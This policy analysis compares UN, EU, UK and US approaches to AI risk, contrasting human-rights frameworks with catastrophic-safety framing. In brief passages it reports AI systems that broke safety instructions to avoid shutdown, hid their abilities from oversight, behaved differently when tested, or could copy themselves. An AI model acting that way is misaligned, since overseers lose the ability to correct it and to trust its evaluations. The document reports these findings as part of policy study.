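The Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to "catastrophic outcomes". It concludes that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems gain autonomy, and that current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel makes more cautious claims about biological weapons. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered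 agents, but it lists the chance of an intentional pandemic among the questions that scientists still understand poorly.

The Panel's findings on rights concern privacy, discrimination, the protection of children and access to justice. It recommends human rights due diligence and impact assessments as established tools for these problems. For autonomous AI systems, it recommends better tests, incident reporting, liability rules and measurable human oversight. It does not explore whether a human rights assessment could also cover loss of control, although a loss of control that killed people would affect the right to life.

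This is a missed opportunity, because the Guiding Principles offer a partial answer to what the Panel calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments can either act on AI before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. Under Principle 24, a company should give priority to harms that would become irremediable if it delayed. A government that adopted the same rule could act to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic without first knowing how likely one is. It would still have to decide how much money and freedom to give up for protection against an uncertain danger, and the Principles contain no formula for that.

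### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue exists to let governments and others exchange experience, and it cannot adopt binding rules. Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

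The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights" as separate sessions in the same three-hour slot on the second day. A small country that sent a single AI specialist had to choose between them. This is weak evidence that the two subjects compete, since such clashes are common at conferences, but the schedule did nothing to bring the safety and human rights groups together.

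In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society participants asked the organisers of the second Dialogue to ground all discussions in international human rights standards. If they succeed, a session on dangerous capabilities would have to consider whose rights are at stake and what remedy those people would have.

### The call for a framework within a year

By September 2026 Guterres himself was describing AI in catastrophic terms. On 16 September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that isolated voluntary pauses, which nobody can verify, would not solve the problem.

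On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to start talks on a global framework for managing AI risk and to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Under his proposal, as described in the UN News account carried by allAfrica (2026), governments would agree on safety measures, standards and ways of testing AI, and developers would have to meet a minimum level of transparency. Independent bodies would evaluate and oversee advanced models, and countries that lack the means to apply the framework would get help. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

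The proposal is clearest about what it covers, advanced models, and about some of the duties. It leaves open which harms count, how to measure their severity and where to set the threshold. Human rights are not among the listed elements. Guterres had been more explicit in July, when, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), he asked for common approaches to testing and risk management grounded in international law. The omission of human rights may mean that the catastrophic safety framing is gaining influence among UN leaders, or only that a list for reporters has to be short.

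Governments could fill one of the gaps with the severity test, which the Human Rights Council has already endorsed. Independent evaluators could then give the human rights office evidence of what a model can do beyond what its maker provides, which the office now lacks. But the call does not create these evaluators, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The evaluators would also need access to American and Chinese companies, which develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

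At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She would make that power a condition of buying the technology. These measures would give victims a remedy and guard against loss of control, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people may struggle to get the companies that sell the models to accept them.

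## How the EU AI Act grades uses by risk to fundamental rights

The EU AI Act ranks many AI risks in law, whereas the Council of Europe and the United Nations mostly leave the ranking to governments and companies. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers, mainly by the use their makers intend, and imposes stricter duties where the possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is greater. A company cannot substitute its own ranking, but it has considerable influence over which tier its product falls into.

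### From banned practices to voluntary codes

Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. The original list, in the text on ETO AGORA, covers:

- manipulating people, or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
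- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation;
- police use of live face recognition and similar tools in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes.

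Some of the Act's bans, such as the one on collecting face images, apply however unlikely the harm is. But the ban on manipulation applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely, so probability matters even in the top risk tier.

The Act's bans depend on more than the severity of the risk. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions and judge their motivation, but border guards may use voice-stress software to judge whether a traveller is lying. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places such software in the high-risk tier. The Commission also considers that border crossing points are not publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live face recognition by police does not apply there. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups including Access Now and Amnesty International,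 objects that emotion recognition remains legal in migration and policing. The objection is fair, since an asylum seeker has at least as much to lose as an office worker.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and that needs an independent check before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice (including elections). The list is exhaustive, so a harmful new use stays out of this tier until the Commission adds it.

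A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider tells customers, in advertisements as well as manuals. If a company markets an AI assistant for every kind of task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising suggests high-risk uses. A customer who adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

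The Act also has transparency duties for AI that could deceive people. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly overview of the Act, gives chatbots and synthetic images, audio, video and text as examples. People must know when they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark synthetic content as artificial. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk AI.

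The Act sets almost no specific duties for all other AI systems, such as spam filters. Providers and users of any AI system must support their staff's AI literacy, and companies can sign voluntary codes of conduct. Data protection, equality and consumer law still apply.

### An asylum tool and the Article 6(3) filter

Suppose a company sells an asylum office a tool that compares an applicant's interview with earlier statements. The tool is high-risk by default because Annex III lists this use. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment.

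Small differences in the tool's function determine its risk grade. The table uses examples from the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, part of the Commission's help service.

| What the tool does | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Corrects the grammar of a decision after the officer has made it | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
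| Looks for unusual patterns in closed cases, for quality control | Exempt | Detects patterns in past decisions |
| Translates an interview or summarises it neutrally | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Labels differences between statements as credibility concerns | High-risk | Helps the officer judge the evidence |
| Infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech | High-risk | Helps the officer decide what to believe |

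A provider cannot take a tool out of the high-risk tier just by requiring a person to approve its output, or by splitting it into parts that look harmless. The European Commission assesses connected parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour.

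The filter in Article 6(3) raises a difficult question of causation because the AI system itself has to pose the significant risk. An asylum officer who rejects a claim may send someone back to persecution, but that danger makes the officer's AI tool high-risk only to the extent that the tool contributes to it. The Act has no standard for how large the contribution must be, and no measure of "significant". The provider classifies the tool by its risk, so nobody has to trace an actual injury back to it, but the requirement that the risk be significant may cancel out this advantage.

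Fundamental rights make it harder to decide what counts as harm. A tool that searches an applicant's phone interferes with privacy, but the interference may be lawful. If only unlawful interference counts as harm, a provider would have to do something like a court's proportionality assessment to find out which rules apply.

The Commission's draft guidelines avoid much of this difficulty. A provider only has to show that its tool meets one of the four conditions, read narrowly, and does no profiling. It does not have to assess separately whether the tool poses a significant risk. To decide whether a task is preparatory, the Commission considers the tool's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. This test is easier to apply than a test of causation, but it does little to measure how bad an error could be.

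For example, if a translation tool turns "they threatened to kill my brother" into "they threatened my brother", an officer may underestimate the danger and reject the claim, and the applicant may face torture after deportation. That harm would rank near the top under the UN's severity test because nobody can undo it. But the filter exempts the translation tool because it only prepares the file. The Service Desk would withdraw the exemption from a system that adds things the applicant did not say, but this seems to concern the tool's intended function rather than its mistakes. The Commission warns in its guidance on lie detectors that officers may rely too heavily on a machine's output, and they could do the same with a summary or a translation.

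The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has ultimate authority to interpret the Act. The provider first decides whether its system is exempt. If so, it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can overrule the provider and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

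### What the high-risk label requires

If the tool labels contradictions as credibility concerns, its provider will have to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life;
- use suitable training and test data, and check the data for bias;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give the asylum office clear instructions and make it possible for staff to oversee and overrule the tool;
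- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- check that the tool complies before selling it, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents.

The asylum office is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. It must follow the tool's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee it, and it must tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. This closes a gap in the Council of Europe's Convention, but only for high-risk systems, so the applicant with the mistranslated interview gets neither the notice nor the explanation under these rules.

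Some deployers of high-risk AI must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, in every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most other private deployers are exempt, such as a company that uses AI to rank job applicants.

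The assessment has six parts:

1. the procedures in which the office will use the tool;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms those people could suffer;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the office will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The office reports the results to the market surveillance authority. Unlike the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, Article 27 sets no factors for grading severity and includes no stage for considering whether to abandon the project. An office could identify a serious danger, describe its safeguards and go ahead without breaching Article 27, though it might still breach human rights law.

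### Product safety as a way to protect rights

Most of these duties come from product safety law, which fits the Act's legal basis in the EU's internal market. EU product rules usually work in stages. Legislators set general requirements, and standards organisations turn them into technical specifications. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the harmonised standards meets the requirements they cover. The manufacturer or an independent body checks the product before sale, and market surveillance authorities watch for problems afterwards.

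The AI Act applies the EU's product-safety method, already used for lifts and toys, to software that affects asylum claims. The software's provider can do the pre-sale check itself, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need a check by an independent body.

The method can protect rights before harm occurs. By the time a court hears a case, an asylum seeker may already have been deported. Requiring providers to test their tools for bias before sale could prevent some wrongful refusals. Logs and documentation could also give a lawyer evidence the applicant could not otherwise get.

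The Act's product-safety approach works less well for deciding how much harm is acceptable. Engineers can test a lift cable against a known load. They can also measure whether an asylum tool makes more mistakes with speakers of one language than another, but no engineering standard can settle whether that difference is lawful. The Act still requires the provider to judge whether the risks that remain after its precautions are acceptable. In a rights case, a court would normally decide that question, and the applicant would have a chance to argue.

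### Rights and risk thresholds

Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks. It wanted a mandatory impact assessment in which anyone developing or deploying an AI system would have to show that it does not violate human rights. On this view, people's rights apply whatever risk tier a system is in, and a government should not decide that some level of violation is too low to matter.

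If the asylum tool wrongly labels 1% of truthful applicants as unreliable and 20,000 truthful people apply, it mislabels 200. Each of the 200 has a separate claim to fair treatment, which the 19,800 correct results do not satisfy, even though a product engineer may regard a 1% error rate as excellent. In legal terms, the objection is that a regulator cannot add up rights and trade them against savings or convenience, as it can with ordinary interests.

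Defenders of the risk-based approach can reply that human rights law already weighs interests through the proportionality test. The EU applied this test when it added bans to Article 5, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains why they are proportionate limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Even the absolute ban on torture involves a judgement of probability in asylum cases, because the European Court of Human Rights forbids removing a person when there are substantial grounds for believing that they face a real risk of ill-treatment.

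Regulators also have to set priorities, because no authority can inspect every program in Europe. The tiers determine who must take precautions in advance, without removing anyone's rights. An asylum office that discriminates using an exempt tool still breaks equality law.

This reply is a convincing defence of having tiers but a weaker one of the Article 6(3) filter, which lets a company with a financial interest in the answer classify its own product. A court assesses proportionality independently, after hearing from the person affected. People whose rights an exempt tool violates can still sue, but they may lack the records to prove their case. Access Now no longer seems to reject risk-based rules altogether, at least in its joint paper with EDRi, which asks that exemptions for smaller companies be proportionate to a system's actual risks.

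### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The European Parliament approved the final version of the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start.

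| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are products or parts of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

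The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance, national authorities and arrangements for checking products, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. The legislators do not mention catastrophic risk as a reason, although they left the start date of the rules for general-purpose AI models unchanged. The postponement therefore shows legislators putting off rights protections because of concerns about cost and readiness, not because of the catastrophic safety framing.

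EDRi and its partners accept that preparations were behind schedule but argue that the EU should have responded with guidance, money and staff. They complain that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment. The Commission contributed to the problem because the Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, and it released only a draft that May. Legislators say they have not lowered the level of protection. That may be fair for many of the final duties, but people who face an Annex III system will wait 16 months longer for those duties to apply.

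A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to launch before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An asylum tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore operate for more than two and a half years without the high-risk safeguards, while a private bank's credit-scoring tool might never have to adopt them.

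The amendments also let deployers refer to parts of a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment, or copy them in. The original Article 27, in the copy on DATUREX, required the fundamental rights assessment to complement any data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. EDRi fears that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as sufficient, even though it often concentrates on data security. An asylum office that did so could overlook a harm that has little to do with personal data, such as officers deferring to the tool. The law still requires the office to meet every requirement of Article 27, but much will depend on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to design.

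Legislators rejected a Commission proposal to end registration for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption, but they shortened the entries, which no longer need to include a summary of the provider's reasons for using the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. The public loses little information about asylum tools, because the Act already keeps entries on migration systems in a non-public part of the database. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents under the Act through market surveillance authorities, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

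AI in machinery has moved largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. EDRi objects that machinery rules deal with physical safety and could miss discrimination or the surveillance of workers. The Commission has to add AI requirements to those rules by August 2028 and keep protection at a consistent level, so the objection may be too pessimistic. But these will be health and safety requirements, which are poorly suited to protecting a right such as privacy.

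One of the Act's two new bans covers AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced them in March 2026, and Parliament proposed a similar ban on intimate material.

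A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system for making such material, or one that can reliably produce it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. An organisation that uses such a system breaks them only if it sets out to make the material. The ban therefore depends partly on what a system can do and how well its safeguards resist misuse, which testers also examine when they assess the risk of biological weapons. Legislators have thus used a method typical of the catastrophic safety framing to protect dignity, privacy and children's rights.

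EDRi agrees that the harms are severe but thinks legislators acted too hastily. It fears that companies will block lawful sexual content and health information to be safe, and that a provider could be liable merely because someone bypassed its safeguards. The final text partly addresses the second concern, because a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban when a determined user gets around them. The provider must still correct misuse that it observes or others report, and its safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The main dispute in the first cases will probably be how much effort counts as adequate.

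## How the UK came to centre on dangerous capabilities

Britain has no law like the AI Act that sorts AI systems into risk tiers. The AI Security Institute does the country's best-known official work on AI risk. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its job then included looking for bias. Since 2025 it has concentrated on how the most capable models could help criminals and hostile states, and on what those models could do without anyone's instructions.

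### Bias and catastrophe in 2023

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement with the EU, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They listed human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that needed attention. They also warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

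The governments' list of concerns was balanced between the two kinds of risk, but their work plan already leaned towards catastrophic risk. They mostly welcomed work on rights that was under way elsewhere, while on frontier AI they set their own agenda to identify shared safety risks, study them scientifically and develop policies and tests.

The new institute's first remit was broader than that work plan. Six days before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then set out four areas for early testing in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

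- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science;
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy;
- the safety and security of systems, including how easily an attacker can break their safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Officials expected to study societal impacts partly after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. This was sensible because discrimination depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, whereas testers can measure a model's hacking skill in a laboratory. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for release decisions.

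### The new name and the narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle divided the work between the institute and the rest of his department. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and dangers from the models themselves. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The rest of the department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports solutions to discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes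 safe and responsible adoption.

The remit centres on catastrophic risks, but it also covers a good deal of serious crime that is not catastrophic. It includes fraud, which has individual victims, and child sexual abuse, which is a grave violation of children's rights. Discrimination in hiring is outside the remit; it is also unlawful, but the victim usually has to bring a civil claim.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the change downgraded ethics and would weaken Britain's voice in international debates. The government replied that little had changed. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding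 what counts as bias and discrimination".

The government's own papers only partly support that answer. Dangerous capabilities were always a priority, as Kyle said, but bias had been one too. DSIT had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things the AI Safety Institute would probably test, and the institute still included societal impacts when it later described its approach to evaluations.

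Kyle's replacement programmes also do a different job. They help companies build fairer software, which is useful, but his letter gave nobody the task of testing frontier models for discrimination before release. He could at least oversee both the programmes and the institute from one department. The government reorganised the departments after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

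### From a test result to a risk finding

The institute classifies risks by what a model can do. Suppose its staff want to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The AI Safety Institute described several kinds of test that could contribute to an answer:

1. Automated question sets give a quick, shallow picture of what the model knows.
2. In red-teaming, specialists spend longer with the model, probing for dangerous help and trying to break its safeguards.
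3. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as web search.
4. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a longer task to carry out with little supervision.

The uplift study comes closest to measuring danger, because it takes account of what a malicious person could already do without AI. In its simplest form, the result is a difference between two success rates:

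$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{web search only})$$

In an invented example, 5% of amateurs complete a laboratory task using web search and 20% complete it with the model's help, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. This describes a capability. Estimating the risk also requires estimates of how many people would try to make a weapon and how often safeguards would stop them from getting help. With ten attempts a year and no safeguards, the model would add 1.5 successes a year. If the safeguards blocked help in nine of the ten attempts, it would add 0.15, a tenth of the risk from the same capability. Both figures assume that making a weapon is as easy as the laboratory task, but it may be much harder.

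Loss of control needs a different second step, because there may be no malicious user to count. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a technology minister, said the institute studies both the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and the "propensity" of models to misbehave. A model that could copy itself to another computer but never tries is less worrying than one that tries whenever it can. Propensity is harder to test than capability, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

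The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks these measurements across successive models. It covers biology and chemistry, hacking, long unsupervised tasks and how much effort experts need to break safeguards. It also covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the institute did not drop every societal question in 2025. Its homepage features a large study of AI persuasion, published in the journal *Science*.

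Cyber capability has advanced fastest. According to gentic.news, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that it was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months. The institute also found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. When tests find a dangerous capability in a closed model, the government therefore has only a few months' warning before something similar may be available to everyone, without safeguards that a company can enforce.

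The institute tests models' cyber abilities with short technical problems and with simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to chain many steps into a complete attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest range without human help in every completed run. Its staff had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it does not show how likely a criminal using the public version would be to break into a defended bank.

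The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The institute, a public body, had measured the models' capabilities, but OpenAI had created the label and set its threshold. In their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of official definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

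A human rights assessor would also ask which groups would suffer most, what remedy they would have, and whether a restriction on the model was proportionate. Capability tests do not answer these questions. An attack that shuts down a benefits office does most damage to people with no savings, but a model's score on a cyber range is the same whoever depends on the network. Victims cannot use the score to claim compensation. A successful test of safeguards does not show whether they also block legitimate requests from a vaccine researcher.

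Much of this is reasonable for a laboratory that cannot restrict anything. Proportionality will matter more if ministers create a power to block a model's release, because they could then limit what companies publish and what the public uses.

### Where discrimination and privacy go

British ministers want regulators to deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", as Narayan told Parliament in April 2026. Under this approach, an employer that uses a hiring tool is subject to the same equality law as one that reads every CV by hand. Narayan had made the same case in February to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, arguing that equality, data protection and human rights law already applies to AI and that the institute complements the regulators (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

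| Harm | Who deals with it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model that could help make a biological weapon | AI Security Institute | Test the model if the developer cooperates |
| AI-made images of child sexual abuse | The institute's criminal misuse team and the Home Office; the police | Research the threat; investigate offenders |
| Hiring tool that marks down women | Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC); employment tribunals | Enforce equality law; award compensation |
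| Police face recognition that invades privacy | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); courts | Enforce data protection law; rule the use unlawful |

Proportionality is central to UK equality and human rights law but missing from the institute's tests. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer whose tool puts women at a particular disadvantage has to show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public bodies to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can sue those that do not.

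Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had declined, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of the training data. A capability test could not have given Bridges this remedy, but the ruling came only after the police had scanned a great many faces. A state laboratory with access to the software could have tested it for bias before the police used it.

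Bridges knew about the cameras, but a job applicant may not know that software ranked her. The EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom cannot easily step in earlier on her behalf, because their powers mostly apply when an organisation deploys or uses AI, rather than to the underlying model. Their officials discussed these powers at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' 4 February hearing, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

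At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, Computer Weekly reports. Sunak said in 2023 that the government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. These figures suggest that Kyle's division of labour assigned bias to the less well-funded side of government. They do not show that catastrophic risk took money from equality work, because the EHRC's budget had stopped growing more than a decade before the institute existed.

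According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to deal with previously unregulated chatbots.

### The human rights inquiry

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protects people from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public hearings. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that affected ethnic minorities most, and software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

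The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that the law is patchy and confused. It objected especially that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to find faults. This is a direct challenge to regulation at the point of use, because an employer can stop using a biased tool but usually cannot retrain the model inside it.

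The committee wants an AI Bill with risk tiers and a single regulator. Companies would need approval before supplying or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence. People would have to be told when AI affects them significantly. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the due diligence duties.

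The committee's list of proposed bans starts with familiar rights concerns, such as emotional inference and the misuse of biometric data. It also includes developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee's reason was "the very serious human rights risks". It therefore stayed within its human rights mandate while making one of the most drastic proposals in the catastrophic safety debate.

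To enforce such a ban, a regulator would have to judge whether a system could evade control, preferably before it was finished. Human rights law has no method for judging this, but the AI Security Institute is trying to develop one. The committee's proposal therefore depends on a kind of test that its more familiar recommendations on bias and privacy largely don't need. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that the institute currently has no statutory power and that developers work with it voluntarily.

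The government had two months to reply. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence. The group and other organisations have since written to Burnham and Narayan to complain.

### Two unfinished promises

The committee also wants the AI Bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a civil society submission to the inquiry, urged the government to speed up ratification. Ministers have not announced a date.

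The other promise concerns frontier models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No bill followed. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights inquiry in October 2025 that the government had described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness feared that such a narrow law would do nothing about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. A year later, ministers still could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

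More recent plans mostly concern security. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that escapes human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Neither measure would help the rejected job applicant, even if adopted.

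In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a wider approach. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to a model before release, or any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of a power to halt deployment and inadequate ways for victims to get redress. The MPs saw no need to choose between rights and the control of dangerous models, and thought Britain might need five kinds of measure together: rules for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety.

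Burnham has put the international part first. On 30 November he told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A G20 deal would need the consent of the United States and China. Britain could ratify the Convention without reopening negotiations, though ministers may want new legislation first.

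## How US federal and state rules separate rights from catastrophe

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. American officials classify AI risk in executive orders, rules for federal agencies, and state statutes, most of which deal mainly with either rights or catastrophe. The clearest exception was a 2024 White House memo on the government's own use of AI, which covered both harm to rights and harm to safety.

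### Two categories in one memo

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies operate. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as memo M-24-10, which defined two categories of AI that needed extra care. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

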